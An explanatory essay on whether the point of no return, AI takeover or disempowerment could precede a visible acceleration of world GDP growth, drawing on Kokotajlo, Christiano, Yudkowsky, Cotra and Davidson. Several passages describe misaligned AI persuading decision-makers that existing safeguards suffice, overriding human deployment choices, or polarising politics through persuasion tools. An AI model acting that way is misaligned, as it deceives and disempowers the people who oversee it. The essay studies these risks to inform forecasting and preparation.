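# Could AI takeover or decisive AI power come before GDP growth speeds up?

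## The growth definitions and the claim against them

Many people who forecast advanced artificial intelligence use economic growth to define when it will have changed the world. On this approach, AI counts as transformative, or an AI "takeoff" has begun, once world output grows at some stated rate. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, describes takeoff as the period in which AI goes from mattering little to mattering more than everything else. The approach is appealing because governments already measure output, and people who disagree about what AI will look like can still bet on a growth rate.

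The best-known objection is Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued that people could lose control of the future while GDP growth still looked normal. He was criticising a definition of takeoff from Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Christiano was not persuaded and still expected growth to speed up first. Much of their disagreement is factual, but some of it depends on how each side defines transformative AI, lost control and faster growth.

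### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a period, usually a year. "Final" means that a loaf of bread counts but the flour in it isn't counted separately. Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of all countries' GDP. In this debate, "growth" means growth adjusted for inflation.

Growth compounds, so a modest difference in the yearly rate makes a large difference to how long output takes to double. At a yearly rate g, doubling takes ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. That comes to about 23 years at 3%, which is roughly the recent rate for the world, and about four years at 19%. Rates well short of 19% would already be strange. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, puts the last single year of world growth above 5% in 2006 and the last five-year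 average above 5% in 1974. (Davidson would not count growth that is only a recovery from a war or disaster.)

### Cotra's criterion and Christiano's test

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the first of the two disputed criteria in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. She defines transformative AI as software with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution, which she specifies as a tenfold speed-up in world economic growth. She explained the arithmetic to Docker (2022), in *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Growth ran at roughly 0.1% a year before the Industrial Revolution and roughly 1% after it. It now runs at 2 to 3%, so another tenfold jump would take it to 20 to 30%. In an earlier interview with Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described the same change as the economy's doubling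 time falling from about 25 years to two and a half.

Cotra chose to define AI by its effect rather than its design. She told Filan she wanted to refer to whatever could make AI progress intensely good or bad, without first settling whether it would be one unified program or many specialised ones, or whether a machine can love. She conceded that this makes the definition somewhat less concrete.

Her criterion is also conditional, since the software must be able to speed growth up tenfold if people "used [it] everywhere that it would be economically profitable", whether or not they actually do. Cotra told Docker that developers might instead direct such systems toward a military advantage. The growth might then never fully appear in the data, but the AI would still count as transformative. Her forecast estimates when the computation needed to train a suitable model would become affordable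 and uses that date as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI, without predicting output.

People often drop the condition when they repeat the definition. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, for example, reports Cotra's definition as AI that drives GWP to grow at 20 to 30% a year. Read literally, that version depends on actual output growth, so a world in which very capable AI is kept in a military laboratory would no longer qualify. Kokotajlo quotes the definition with the condition included and still objects to it. The condition removes the deployment lag (the wait between a capability existing and its wide use), but it leaves open whether the abilities that could speed up the economy are the same ones that could cause people to lose control.

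Christiano defined takeoff speed by realised output from the start. In a 2018 post, he proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, a complete eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. Takeoff is fast if output doubles within a year without a complete four-year doubling first.

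The word "complete" matters because a year in which output doubles will normally also fall within a four-year period in which output at least doubles. If growth runs at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in successive years, output reaches 2.4 times its starting level, and takeoff is slow even if output doubles again in the fifth year. If growth instead runs at 3%, 3% and 6% and then jumps to 100%, takeoff is fast.

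"Slow" is a somewhat misleading label, since a four-year doubling requires growth about six times the recent rate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom earlier used "slow takeoff" for a transition lasting decades or centuries. Davidson reads Christiano's test as a limit on how abruptly doubling times may shrink. He calls a ratio of 4 or more between successive doubling times fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. For example, doublings that take 24, 8, 2 and 1 years have ratios of 3, 4 and 2. AI Impacts searched world history for fast cases, in which output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long, and found them only before 3000 BC.

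Cotra's criterion, as she stated it, is about what AI could do, whereas Christiano's is about actual changes in the economy. Davidson draws the same distinction between "capabilities takeoff speed", which is how fast AI abilities improve, and "impact takeoff speed", which is how fast their effects build up. In the summary of his work that Open Philanthropy published, he warns that capabilities might grow explosively while GDP responds barely or very late. He also describes an extreme case in which regulation keeps AI out of the economy almost entirely until a misaligned system suddenly disempowers humanity.

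Neither criterion depends on who is in charge. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of Christiano's debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, notes in passing that the soaring GDP might be measured by AIs after they have wiped out humanity. The four-year doubling could come after people have lost control, and takeoff would still count as slow.

### What it means to lose control

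The participants use several terms for the event that might come before growth, and these do not pick out the same moment.

The *point of no return* is the date Kokotajlo cares about. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, he defines it as the time when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He doesn't think it has to be a literal day, since their influence could decline over several years. In one of his examples, no AI is in power and AI is still weak at everything except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously any more.

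Readers objected that a point of no return exists only relative to somebody's means of acting. A strong net can catch a falling ball later than a weak one can, so the last moment to catch the ball depends on the net. Kokotajlo agreed and said he meant the point relative to a particular group and the influence that group has today. This makes the concept usable for planning, but the point is very hard to date because no statistical office could record it and the people passing it might not notice.

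A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead big enough for one actor to dominate all others. Bostrom's definition, which Davidson quotes, requires advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The actor may be an AI, a company or a state, and may choose not to use the lead. Some writers suggest that the United States held such an advantage just after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs, though its few bombs would probably not have been enough. It did not try to rule the world with them.

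*Takeover* means that AI systems, or a small group using them, seize control that others cannot take back. *Disempowerment* is broader and means that humans in general lose effective influence over the future, whether or not anyone seized control. In accounts of gradual disempowerment, AI outperforms people in one domain after another, and institutions come to depend less on humans and to serve them less. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these accounts and points out that they take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted.

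Most of these events can happen without the others. An actor can hold a decisive advantage for years without a takeover. Gradual disempowerment can happen without any single actor having a decisive lead. An AI could also attack civilisation and perish along with it, which would end human influence without giving the AI domination. In Kokotajlo's persuasion example, the point of no return passes before any of the other events on the list has happened.

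By definition, an irreversible takeover cannot come before the point of no return, because until that point people could still do a good deal to prevent it. The claim that control is lost before growth speeds up is therefore easiest to defend if losing control means passing the point of no return, and harder if it means an open takeover. Someone could consistently accept the first version and reject the second.

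### How much growth, and how soon

The other half of the claim is just as ambiguous, because "before growth speeds up" can mean at least three things. People lose control:

- (a) before growth reaches an extraordinary rate, such as 30% a year;
- (b) before growth rises measurably at all, which in practice means clearly above its recent range, say past 5%;
- (c) before AI has any large economic effect, including on revenue and investment.

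*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) provides a threshold for (a). It defines explosive growth as a year in which real GWP exceeds 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. Using the earlier peak excludes years when output only recovers from a fall. If output fell by a third one year and returned to its old level the next, growth in the second year would be 50%, but the world would be no richer than before the fall.

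Version (b) requires much more, and it depends partly on how well growth can be measured. World growth varies from year to year, so it could take several years to distinguish a rise of half a percentage point from noise. A boom in one country also has a smaller effect on world growth than on that country's own. If an economy that makes up a quarter of GWP went from 3% growth to 11%, world growth would rise by only about two percentage points.

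Version (c) is the strongest of the three. It normally implies (b), and (b) implies (a), assuming that AI drives the growth and that growth passes through the lower rates on its way up. The reverse implications do not hold. For example, large AI revenues before any loss of control would refute (c) but not (a) or (b).

Kokotajlo's claim lies between (a) and (b). His essay says that the point of no return is reasonably likely to come before world GDP grows "noticeably faster than usual". That phrase is vague, but he clarified in a reply to a reader that he had in mind a yearly rate of, say, 9% or more. If the point of no return came while world growth stood at 7%, more than double its recent rate, Kokotajlo's claim and (a) would both be true, but (b) would be false.

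| Yearly growth | Doubling time | What the rate marks |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years | roughly the recent world rate |
| 5% | about 14 years | clearly above the recent range |
| 9% | about 8 years | "noticeably faster" growth, as Kokotajlo clarified it |
| 19% | about 4 years | the four-year doubling in Christiano's test |
| 20–30% | about 3.8 to 2.6 years | what Cotra's transformative AI could cause if widely used |
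| 100% | 1 year | the one-year doubling in Christiano's test |

Kokotajlo does not defend (c). He considers the objection that major commercial uses of AI should come before any point of no return, so the valuation of AI companies might be a better measure. He agrees that the market value of the leading AI projects is a significantly better proxy than GWP. In one of his own scenarios, AI is already hugely profitable and widely feared by the time humans lose control.

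In the 2020 essay, he says that his arguments are not conclusive and that the point of no return could come at the same time as faster growth, or even years after it. Looking back on the essay later, he wrote that the point of no return would probably come first. His case against growth as a measure requires only that the two events could easily happen years apart, in either order, because the date of one would then be a poor guide to the date of the other.

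The order matters because ordinary growth figures reassure people. Kokotajlo reports hearing that transformative AI must be at least five years off, since otherwise AI would already be adding to world growth. He also reports hearing that anyone who gives it even odds by 2032 should give nearly even odds to 8% growth by 2025. Both inferences assume that growth comes first and builds up gradually. If so, waiting for the statistics is more reasonable. Astral Codex Ten describes how a slow takeoff would allow time to prepare, because governments would see that something enormous was happening and researchers could test systems a little below human level before they had to deal with stronger ones. If humans lose control before growth speeds up, that preparation has to happen while growth still looks normal. A government that waited until output had doubled in four years would have lost most of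 its options by the time it acted, and so would a researcher who waited that long to start training that takes a decade to become useful.

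## The argument from two capabilities and two delays

The central argument of Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) doesn't depend on any particular story of how AI might take over. Kokotajlo considers technologies other than AI that could make the world economy grow much faster, such as space mining, fusion power and 3D printing, and thinks each is unlikely to do so within about twenty years. Robots might, but only because of advances in AI vision, motor control and language understanding. So if growth does speed up in that period, AI is very probably the cause, and the speed-up will come some time after AI gains the necessary abilities.

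This is also why he objects to forecasting AI from growth trends. Some people have told him, for example, that transformative AI is very unlikely because world growth has stagnated over the past century or so. He compares this kind of forecasting to extrapolating global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

Like faster GDP growth, a point of no return caused by AI would result from AI's abilities. But the two events may result from different abilities and follow them after different delays. Kokotajlo therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the events to happen at about the same time. That person would have to show that the abilities are closely related and that the delays are similar.

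### The argument as an inequality

People lose control before growth visibly speeds up if

D + d < G + L + s

where

- D is the date when AI first has abilities that could bring about a point of no return;
- d is the delay between that date and the point of no return itself;
- G is the date when AI first has abilities that could speed up growth;
- L is the deployment lag before those abilities speed growth up;
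- s is the time it takes for the statistics to show it.

The last term, s, matters only if the question is what people could have known. Growth might already be 9% when people lose control, while the latest published figures still show ordinary growth. For a jump that large, s is probably only about a year.

For growth to come first, D − G must be greater than L + s − d, which means useful AI has to arrive before dangerous AI by more than the difference between the two delays. Suppose AI that could speed up growth arrives in 2030, takes six years to spread and shows up in the statistics a year later, in 2037. Suppose also that dangerous AI arrives in 2034 and the point of no return follows within a year. People would then lose control at least two years before faster growth appeared in the statistics, even though useful AI arrived four years before dangerous AI.

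Kokotajlo gives reasons to expect both parts of the inequality to favour an early loss of control. One is that new AI abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems and become cheaper later. AI that replaces ordinary workers has to cost less than they do, but an AI that is the real power behind a political faction could cost a million dollars a day and still be worth it to the faction. So D could come before G even if politics and ordinary work required equal intelligence.

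The delays may also differ. To speed up the whole economy, companies have to design and test new products, build factories and chip plants, and compete with established firms that have already paid their fixed costs. To get past the point of no return, an unaligned AI might only have to persuade the people in charge that existing safeguards work and that those calling for more are paranoid. Kokotajlo expects plenty of respected humans to be saying this already, so the AI would only need to support them.

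Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gives a further reason for the delays to differ: different parties control them. People decide how quickly to deploy AI, and regulation, caution and resistance from threatened workers slow deployment. If misaligned AI systems realise that they can disempower humanity, they can override those decisions. Davidson also notes some things that could shorten the deployment lag. For example, aligned superhuman AI might honestly persuade regulators to let people use it to cure diseases.

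Kokotajlo's point about the burden of proof works well against people who want to infer the date of the point of no return from growth statistics. They only need the totals D + d and G + L + s to be close, and the differences could cancel if, say, useful AI arrived four years earlier and took four years longer to have its effect. But that would be a coincidence, and they would need evidence for it. The point has much less force against someone like Christiano, who expects growth to speed up first, because he needs D + d to be clearly larger than G + L + s, not close to it. Kokotajlo's later view that people will probably lose control first needs just as much support, since it also depends on an estimate of every term.

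The blogger Scott Alexander estimates both delays in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He measures them from the same event, the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, so the comparison depends only on how long each delay lasts. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing at least half of those jobs within ten years, and a 25% chance that it will within three. He gives the same probabilities for reaching the point of no return within the same periods, which he defines as when humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them.

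The estimates match partly because Alexander thinks the same obstacle could delay both faster GDP growth and the point of no return. Reaching the point of no return probably takes either superhuman AI in wide use or much stronger AI with some unknown amount of use. In his most likely scenario, GDP rises sharply in the late 2030s and early 2040s, and the point of no return comes at about the same time. He calls his estimate for the point of no return "hand-wavey", and his definitions make the comparison with Kokotajlo's claim harder. World growth could pass 9% well before AI does half of all knowledge work. But Kokotajlo's point of no return could come well before Alexander's, because people working on AI risk could lose their influence while humanity could still stop an AI.

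### Does variance favour an early loss of control?

Kokotajlo says that "variance and uncertainty are on my side". To help test this with made-up numbers, suppose someone's best guess is that the point of no return will come in 2035 and that growth will visibly speed up in 2036. Their uncertainty about each date follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a standard deviation of four years for the point of no return and three years for growth. About two thirds of the probability for each date lies within one standard deviation of the best guess.

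If the dates are independent, the gap between them is also normal, with a mean of 1 year and a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 years. The point of no return comes first if the gap is positive, which has probability Φ(1/5), or about 58%. Here Φ(x) is the chance that a normal variable is no more than x standard deviations above its mean.

Treating the dates as independent is unrealistic, though, because faster AI progress would bring both forward. If their correlation is ρ, the variance of the gap between them is 4² + 3² − 2ρ × 4 × 3. When ρ is 0.9, the variance falls to 3.4 and the standard deviation to about 1.8 years, which raises the probability that the point of no return comes first to about 71%.

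| Best guess | Chance the point of no return comes first, independent dates | The same, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Point of no return one year earlier | 58% | 71% |
| Same year | 50% | 50% |
| Growth one year earlier | 42% | 29% |

More uncertainty about the gap moves the answer toward 50% from either direction. Kokotajlo can reasonably tell someone who is fairly confident that growth will come first to be less confident. In the bottom row, the added uncertainty raises the chance of losing control first from 29% to 42%, but it can't raise that chance past 50%. For someone who already expects people to lose control first, as Kokotajlo later did, more uncertainty is a reason to be less confident in that view.

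Variance does support his claim that growth is a poor proxy. If the best guesses are 2035 for the point of no return and 2036 for faster growth, and the two dates are independent, they would be more than three years apart about 56% of the time. With a correlation of 0.9, this falls to about 15%. So anyone defending growth as a measure of timing should argue that the dates are highly correlated, although a high correlation would also make them more confident about which event comes first.

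Variance could make an early loss of control more likely than not if control can be lost in more than one way. Kokotajlo lists several routes to a point of no return and says that having more than one makes it more likely that at least one comes before growth. Control is then lost at the earliest of several dates, which tends to be well before the average. If three independent routes each have a best guess of 2036 and a standard deviation of four years, the expected date of the earliest is more than three years before 2036. If the growth date is also independent and has the same distribution, each of the four dates is equally likely to be the earliest, so growth has only a one in four chance of coming first.

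That example makes Kokotajlo's argument look stronger than it is. The routes mostly depend on the same underlying AI progress, so their dates would be correlated, and if they always moved together, three routes would support his argument no more than one. People may also block some of them. The number of routes matters less than how different they are and how likely each is to happen at all.

### The fork

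Kokotajlo also sketches what he calls a fork argument. If the strategically relevant AI skills arrive together, a sudden takeoff is more likely, and growth would speed up only shortly after the point of no return, when people would no longer need GDP figures to know that something had happened. If the skills arrive separately, the ones that speed up the economy could come before or after the dangerous ones, so growth is again a poor proxy.

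The case in which skills arrive together is weaker than it looks, because those skills can still improve slowly. Kokotajlo describes AI moving from being unable to do anything important, to doing everything badly and expensively, to doing everything well and cheaply. The middle stage could last a decade, in which case companies would use AI for more work as its price fell, and growth might rise roughly in step with the danger. His argument for a sudden takeoff also depends on the middle stage being short, or on a single expensive AI being dangerous long before cheap ones are useful.

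If the skills arrive separately, Kokotajlo's argument also needs their order, or the gap between them, to be hard to predict. Separate skills might still arrive in a dependable order, and then growth could be a very good guide. If the skills that speed up growth reliably came ten years before the dangerous ones, and companies put them to use within three, faster growth would give people about seven years' warning. Unpredictability is plausible, given how often AI has mastered supposedly hard skills before supposedly easy ones, but it doesn't follow from the skills being separate.

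So neither branch holds without further support. Kokotajlo calls the argument a sketch and states both branches as matters of degree. It is still a fair challenge to anyone who assumes, without giving reasons, that faster GDP growth will provide a useful warning.

### More ways to be useful than to be dangerous

Kokotajlo discusses the objection that AI might cause a point of no return in several ways but could be economically useful in many more. If abilities arrive in a fairly random order, some useful ones should come before the first dangerous one, and growth should already have sped up a bit by then.

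He replies that to speed up world growth, AI has to automate a larger share of human tasks than has been normal historically. He uses 30% as an illustration and says it "doesn't seem crazy" that the tasks automated by then would include enough to make at least one point of no return possible. The reply relies on the difference between people losing control, which takes only one sufficient set of AI skills, and world growth, which is a total over the whole economy. An AI that does excellent legal research is useful, but it hardly changes world output.

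Kokotajlo's reply leaves out how fast the automation happens. Davidson suggests that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks done in 1700, when most people worked in agriculture. That automation took three centuries, so world growth never came near 9% for long. Automating 30% of tasks would probably look like ordinary progress if it took fifty years, but not if it took three.

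Davidson's estimates allow a rough calculation of how fast it would have to be. He thinks AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, which was then roughly $100 trillion. Raising world growth from 3% to 9% would take about $6 trillion of additional output every year. At Davidson's ratio of tasks to output, AI would have to take over another 12% of cognitive tasks each year to add that much, and the total would reach Kokotajlo's 30% after two and a half years of 9% growth.

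Davidson is more sympathetic to the objection. He gives only about a 15% chance that AI able to disempower humanity will exist before AI adds $3 trillion a year to the economy, not counting its work on AI research. He calls this estimate especially non-robust. By his estimates, $3 trillion corresponds to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expects AI to be able to do more than 60% of them, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. He adds that people will train AI to be good at valuable work and mostly won't train it to take over the world. They will also reorganise their work to make AI more useful and, he hopes, take precautions against a takeover.

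Davidson's 60% and 85% are shares of tasks that AI *could* do, while Kokotajlo's 30% is the share it has actually automated. These shares differ because of the deployment lag, so Davidson's 85% doesn't directly contradict Kokotajlo's reply. Davidson's best guess is that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. If AI is aligned, he expects actual use to take about ten years to go from 20% of tasks to over 95%.

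Under those guesses, both of them could be right. If use spreads evenly over the ten years, AI takes over about 7.5% of tasks each year. This adds a little under $4 trillion a year, enough for world growth of about 7%. AI could pass the 85% mark within three years, so dangerous AI would exist while growth was well above normal but still below the 9% that Kokotajlo had in mind. This arithmetic is crude, since use could spread much faster in some years than in others and bottlenecks could hold output down. It also assumes that people are already using AI for 20% of tasks when it first becomes able to do them, which is optimistic about deployment. If use started later, growth would be lower when dangerous AI arrived.

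The $3 trillion threshold is also a much lower bar than 9% growth. It is about 3% of world output, so if AI's contribution built up over three years it would add only about one percentage point to growth in each. Any future in which dangerous AI arrives before the $3 trillion is also one in which it arrives before AI-driven growth of 9%. Davidson's 15% is therefore a minimum for the chance that dangerous AI comes before growth at Kokotajlo's threshold, and the chance could be a lot higher. (The point of no return itself might come somewhat later than the AI that makes it possible, or earlier if weaker AI is enough.)

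Supporters of the objection would need evidence that AI will be useful across much of the economy for years before it has any complete set of dangerous skills, and that companies will deploy it quickly enough for growth to rise within those years. Showing that useful abilities outnumber dangerous ones isn't enough. Kokotajlo's side would need to identify at least one dangerous set of skills that AI is likely to have while most work is still unautomated, and to show that an AI or its users could act on those skills faster than companies could reorganise. If one such set is possible, growth can't be relied on as a warning, but a claim that people will *probably* lose control first needs probabilities for the skills and for both delays.

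### Kokotajlo's caveats and later review

Kokotajlo labelled *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* "strong opinion, lightly held". He granted that the events could come together or in the opposite order, and he warned readers not to rely heavily on his historical comparison with European conquest. He conceded more in the comments on the copy he posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, where he agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than GWP, because growth would presumably speed up in a few countries first. Using that measure shortens L in the inequality, which leaves less time for people to lose control before the GDP figures show faster growth. He thought most of his points survived the change. After an exchange about growth before 1700, he also said that the Industrial Revolution was weaker evidence than he had thought for a disconnect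 between growth and the point of no return.

By early 2022 Kokotajlo had reviewed the essay for a vote on the best posts of 2020 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. He still stood by it and said he referred back to it constantly. He thought the focus on GWP was distracting people from the measures that matter. He also complained that few people had argued for the opposing view in any detail, although many seemed to hold it. Christiano had told him that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than past products, which would make L smaller. Kokotajlo found this helpful but didn't significantly change his mind.

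Kokotajlo also wrote in the review that most of the risk from AI comes from scenarios in which the point of no return arrives before GWP speeds up. This could be true even if growth usually comes first, because faster growth would give people warning and a chance to respond. Suppose growth speeds up before AI becomes dangerous in 60% of futures, and 10% of those end in catastrophe. In the other 40%, AI becomes dangerous first, and 30% of those end in catastrophe. The overall risk is then 18%, and two thirds of it comes from the less common order. Someone who agreed with Christiano about the likely order could therefore still have good reason to prepare mainly for the futures in which growth gives no warning.

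## The reply that growth should come first

Christiano expects AI that could take over the world to arrive in an economy that weaker AI has already transformed, in which case faster growth would give people some warning. The dispute goes back to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected gradual change over decades, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected AI to become vastly superhuman within a few hours to a few years. Christiano took up Hanson's side ten years later, though he expects much faster change than Hanson did.

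### Why weaker AI should transform the economy first

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that someone will have a slightly less capable AI before anyone has one that could take over the world, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. In his view, this earlier AI would have almost as large an effect on growth and on its owner's military power. He expects AI that can raise growth to 50% a year to come before AI that can raise it to 100%, probably by years rather than months or decades.

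He supports this with an argument about funding. Suppose a company can raise $X to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", because the owner would have had six months of enormous profits. The same goes for military power. If an AI would give one side a decisive strategic advantage, a rival could have spent less money earlier to gain a fairly large advantage and used it to take the first side's property.

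Christiano also thinks developers will be trying to make AI useful the whole time. If the ability to learn any task makes AI much more valuable, they will build it in as early as they can, even if the first versions are slow or expensive. General AI would then start out weak and improve, rather than jump from useless to overwhelming when one missing ingredient was added late. Similarly, he expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. He also argues that since companies take a long time to put current AI to use and would put very powerful AI to use quickly, AI of intermediate power should take an intermediate time.

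The short development cycles that Christiano mentioned to Kokotajlo strengthen this part of the case. A company that sells AI as software can improve it and send the new version to every customer without building a factory. The weaker AI therefore needs less of a head start to speed up growth. But fast distribution also shortens the delay before some dangerous uses, since a persuasive AI would reach politicians and voters through the same updates.

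The funding argument gives good reason to expect AI to earn a lot of money before it can take over, but AI could do that without speeding up world growth much. Suppose the cheaper system costs $50 billion to train and earns $500 billion in its six months. Its investors get back ten times their money, but its earnings, at a yearly rate of $1 trillion, are only about 1% of world output. So the argument is strong evidence against the view that people will lose control before AI has any large economic effect, but much weaker evidence against Kokotajlo's claim, which is about growth of 9% or more. To answer Kokotajlo, Christiano also needs the weaker AI to be useful across most of the economy and, probably, to have years to spread.

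### Does impact have to grow smoothly?

Yudkowsky went through Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage on 14 September 2021, and the two then argued directly. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), came out that November.

Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful AI will have precursors, but he denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of human brain machinery, he says, but they have not got 10% of the way to the Moon. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. Technology has to turn into ability and ability into impact, and he thinks either step can involve a jump even when the technology improves steadily.

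Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper about a benchmark, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. The AI improves at the same rate throughout, but only the later tripling makes it smarter than the people whose work it could do.

Nuclear fission is Yudkowsky's clearest example of a threshold. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces k times as many in the next. After 10,000 generations, a k of 0.999 leaves about one neutron for every 22,000 at the start, while a k of 1.001 multiplies the neutrons by about 22,000. The first reactor, at the University of Chicago, was just below the threshold of k = 1 an hour before it crossed it. Yudkowsky expects self-improving AI to cross a similar threshold, so AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or an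 hour, before AI that is great at it.

The analogy makes a sudden jump in AI's abilities plausible, but it doesn't show how useful AI will be just before the jump. A nuclear pile slightly below the critical point produces hardly any power, whereas an AI that can't quite sustain its own improvement might still do accounts, answer customers and write software. For growth to stay normal until the threshold, such an AI would have to be economically unimportant, like the pile, or too new for companies to have adopted it.

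Christiano replies to the chimpanzee example that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for making technology or doing science, so a simple change could make their descendants much better at both. AI companies will be selecting for these abilities. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to have a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but a company that cared about profit would have had one from the start.

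Yudkowsky replies that the example still shows that some mind designs gain a huge range of new abilities from a small change. Evolution selected human brains for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but few genetic changes were needed to produce brains that could also build a nuclear plant. AI developers might find such a design before shallower AI has had time to spread through the economy.

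This seems right, but it shows only what might happen. Christiano's argument requires useful AI to come early, and Yudkowsky's example doesn't show that it can't, since there was no market for apes with partly general intelligence. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which criticises Christiano's answer, reports only a small shift toward expecting a very fast takeoff. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives Yudkowsky less support. It defines a discontinuity as an advance well above what past progress would predict, measured in years of progress at the old rate. It finds no convincing reason to think a large discontinuity is more likely for AI than for other technologies, where they are extremely rare.

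Some of what Christiano predicted in 2021 has since happened. He expected coding assistants to start out bad, improve gradually, and greatly speed up programming before AI became overwhelming. Yudkowsky replied that OpenAI's Codex had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. By 2025 the trend looked steady. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, summarising her interview with Kokotajlo, cites findings from METR, which tests AI systems, that AI could reliably complete coding tasks that take people about an hour and that this length had been doubling every six months.

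That is evidence that capability grows continuously, but it doesn't establish that output does too. Christiano's own account of self-improvement shows how much the two can differ. In the 2021 exchange, he imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research. The next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, the whole series would take 12 months. Progress would be continuous throughout, but if output then doubled within a year, meeting Christiano's test would require most of the earlier four-year doubling to happen before AI had even doubled the speed of research.

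### Would regulation keep growth on trend?

Yudkowsky doubts that useful AI would change the growth figures, even if it came years before dangerous AI. In what he calls his mainline view, growth stays at 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead". He thinks rules and bureaucracy limit output more than technology does. For example, researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the wait is for approval and distribution, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time.

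He makes the same point about housing and migration. He says governments that badly wanted to double GDP could open their borders and let people build houses, but they don't. Perfect AI translation would remove only one of the many barriers to hiring people abroad. Astral Codex Ten reports that Yudkowsky has seriously suggested AI could end the world before self-driving cars go on sale to ordinary people. An AI attacking humanity wouldn't need the government permission that car makers need.

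Such rules might not hold if breaking them were worth trillions. Housing and migration are good evidence that rich countries can turn down very large gains for decades, but they are not close parallels to AI. Much of the gain from open borders would go to people who can't vote in the countries concerned, whereas large companies that already lobby governments would receive much of the gain from AI. Workers and professional bodies who stood to lose would lobby too, and they have often won in medicine and law. The most likely outcome is that AI spreads quickly through software, marketing and research and slowly through hospitals and building sites.

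A patchwork of rules makes rapid growth harder but not impossible. If rules held half the economy to 3% growth, the other half would have to grow at 15% for the total to reach 9%. If they held back four fifths of the economy, the remaining fifth would have to grow at 33%. These figures use each part's initial share of output, but the shares would change. If AI made the unregulated goods much cheaper, people might spend a smaller part of their income on them, and the regulated part would then make up more of the economy.

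Competition between countries is a better argument for Christiano. Yudkowsky's argument requires regulation to hold in nearly every large country, since just one that let companies use AI freely could raise world growth by itself. A country with a quarter of world output would have to grow at 27% for world growth to reach 9% while everyone else stayed at 3%. That is very fast growth, but even a much lower rate would be obvious in the country's own statistics, and governments that saw a rival growing at 12% would have a strong reason to relax their own rules. How much this helps Christiano's case depends on timing, because legislatures can take years to copy a successful policy, and rival governments might put their best AI into weapons and intelligence work before factories.

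Regulation also does little to stop companies from using AI on their own research. An AI company doesn't need approval to have its models write code or run experiments, so AI could improve very quickly while the rest of the economy hardly changes. Christiano conceded a similar point when he told Yudkowsky that a hard takeoff was very likely if people couldn't or wouldn't use AI to speed up AI progress, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. He was talking about AI research, where rules are weakest, but a similar delay in the rest of the economy would produce the growth pattern that Yudkowsky expects.

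Christiano replied that a race to improve AI would itself have large economic effects. By the time "things get crazy", he expected Google alone to be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chip production to have increased hugely, and AI investment across the industry to be in the trillions. Yudkowsky agreed that such spending could add hundreds of billions of dollars a year to GDP, but said his own model nearly ruled out the later stages of Christiano's picture. This was one of their few disagreements about something measurable. However, an extra $1 trillion of output a year is only about 1% of the world total, so AI investment could reach the level Christiano described while world growth stayed under 5%.

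*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* argues that if governments block innovation in housing and medicine, people still need a term for a world with very strong AI tools that aren't making everybody rich. A participant in a forum discussion of Eli Dourado's *Heretical thoughts on AI* argues that doubts about AI's economic effects are a reason to expect a slow takeoff with little effect on the economy, not a sudden jump in AI's abilities. This is fair, and it means that Yudkowsky's arguments about regulation and thresholds don't depend on each other, because regulation could keep growth normal even if AI improved gradually.

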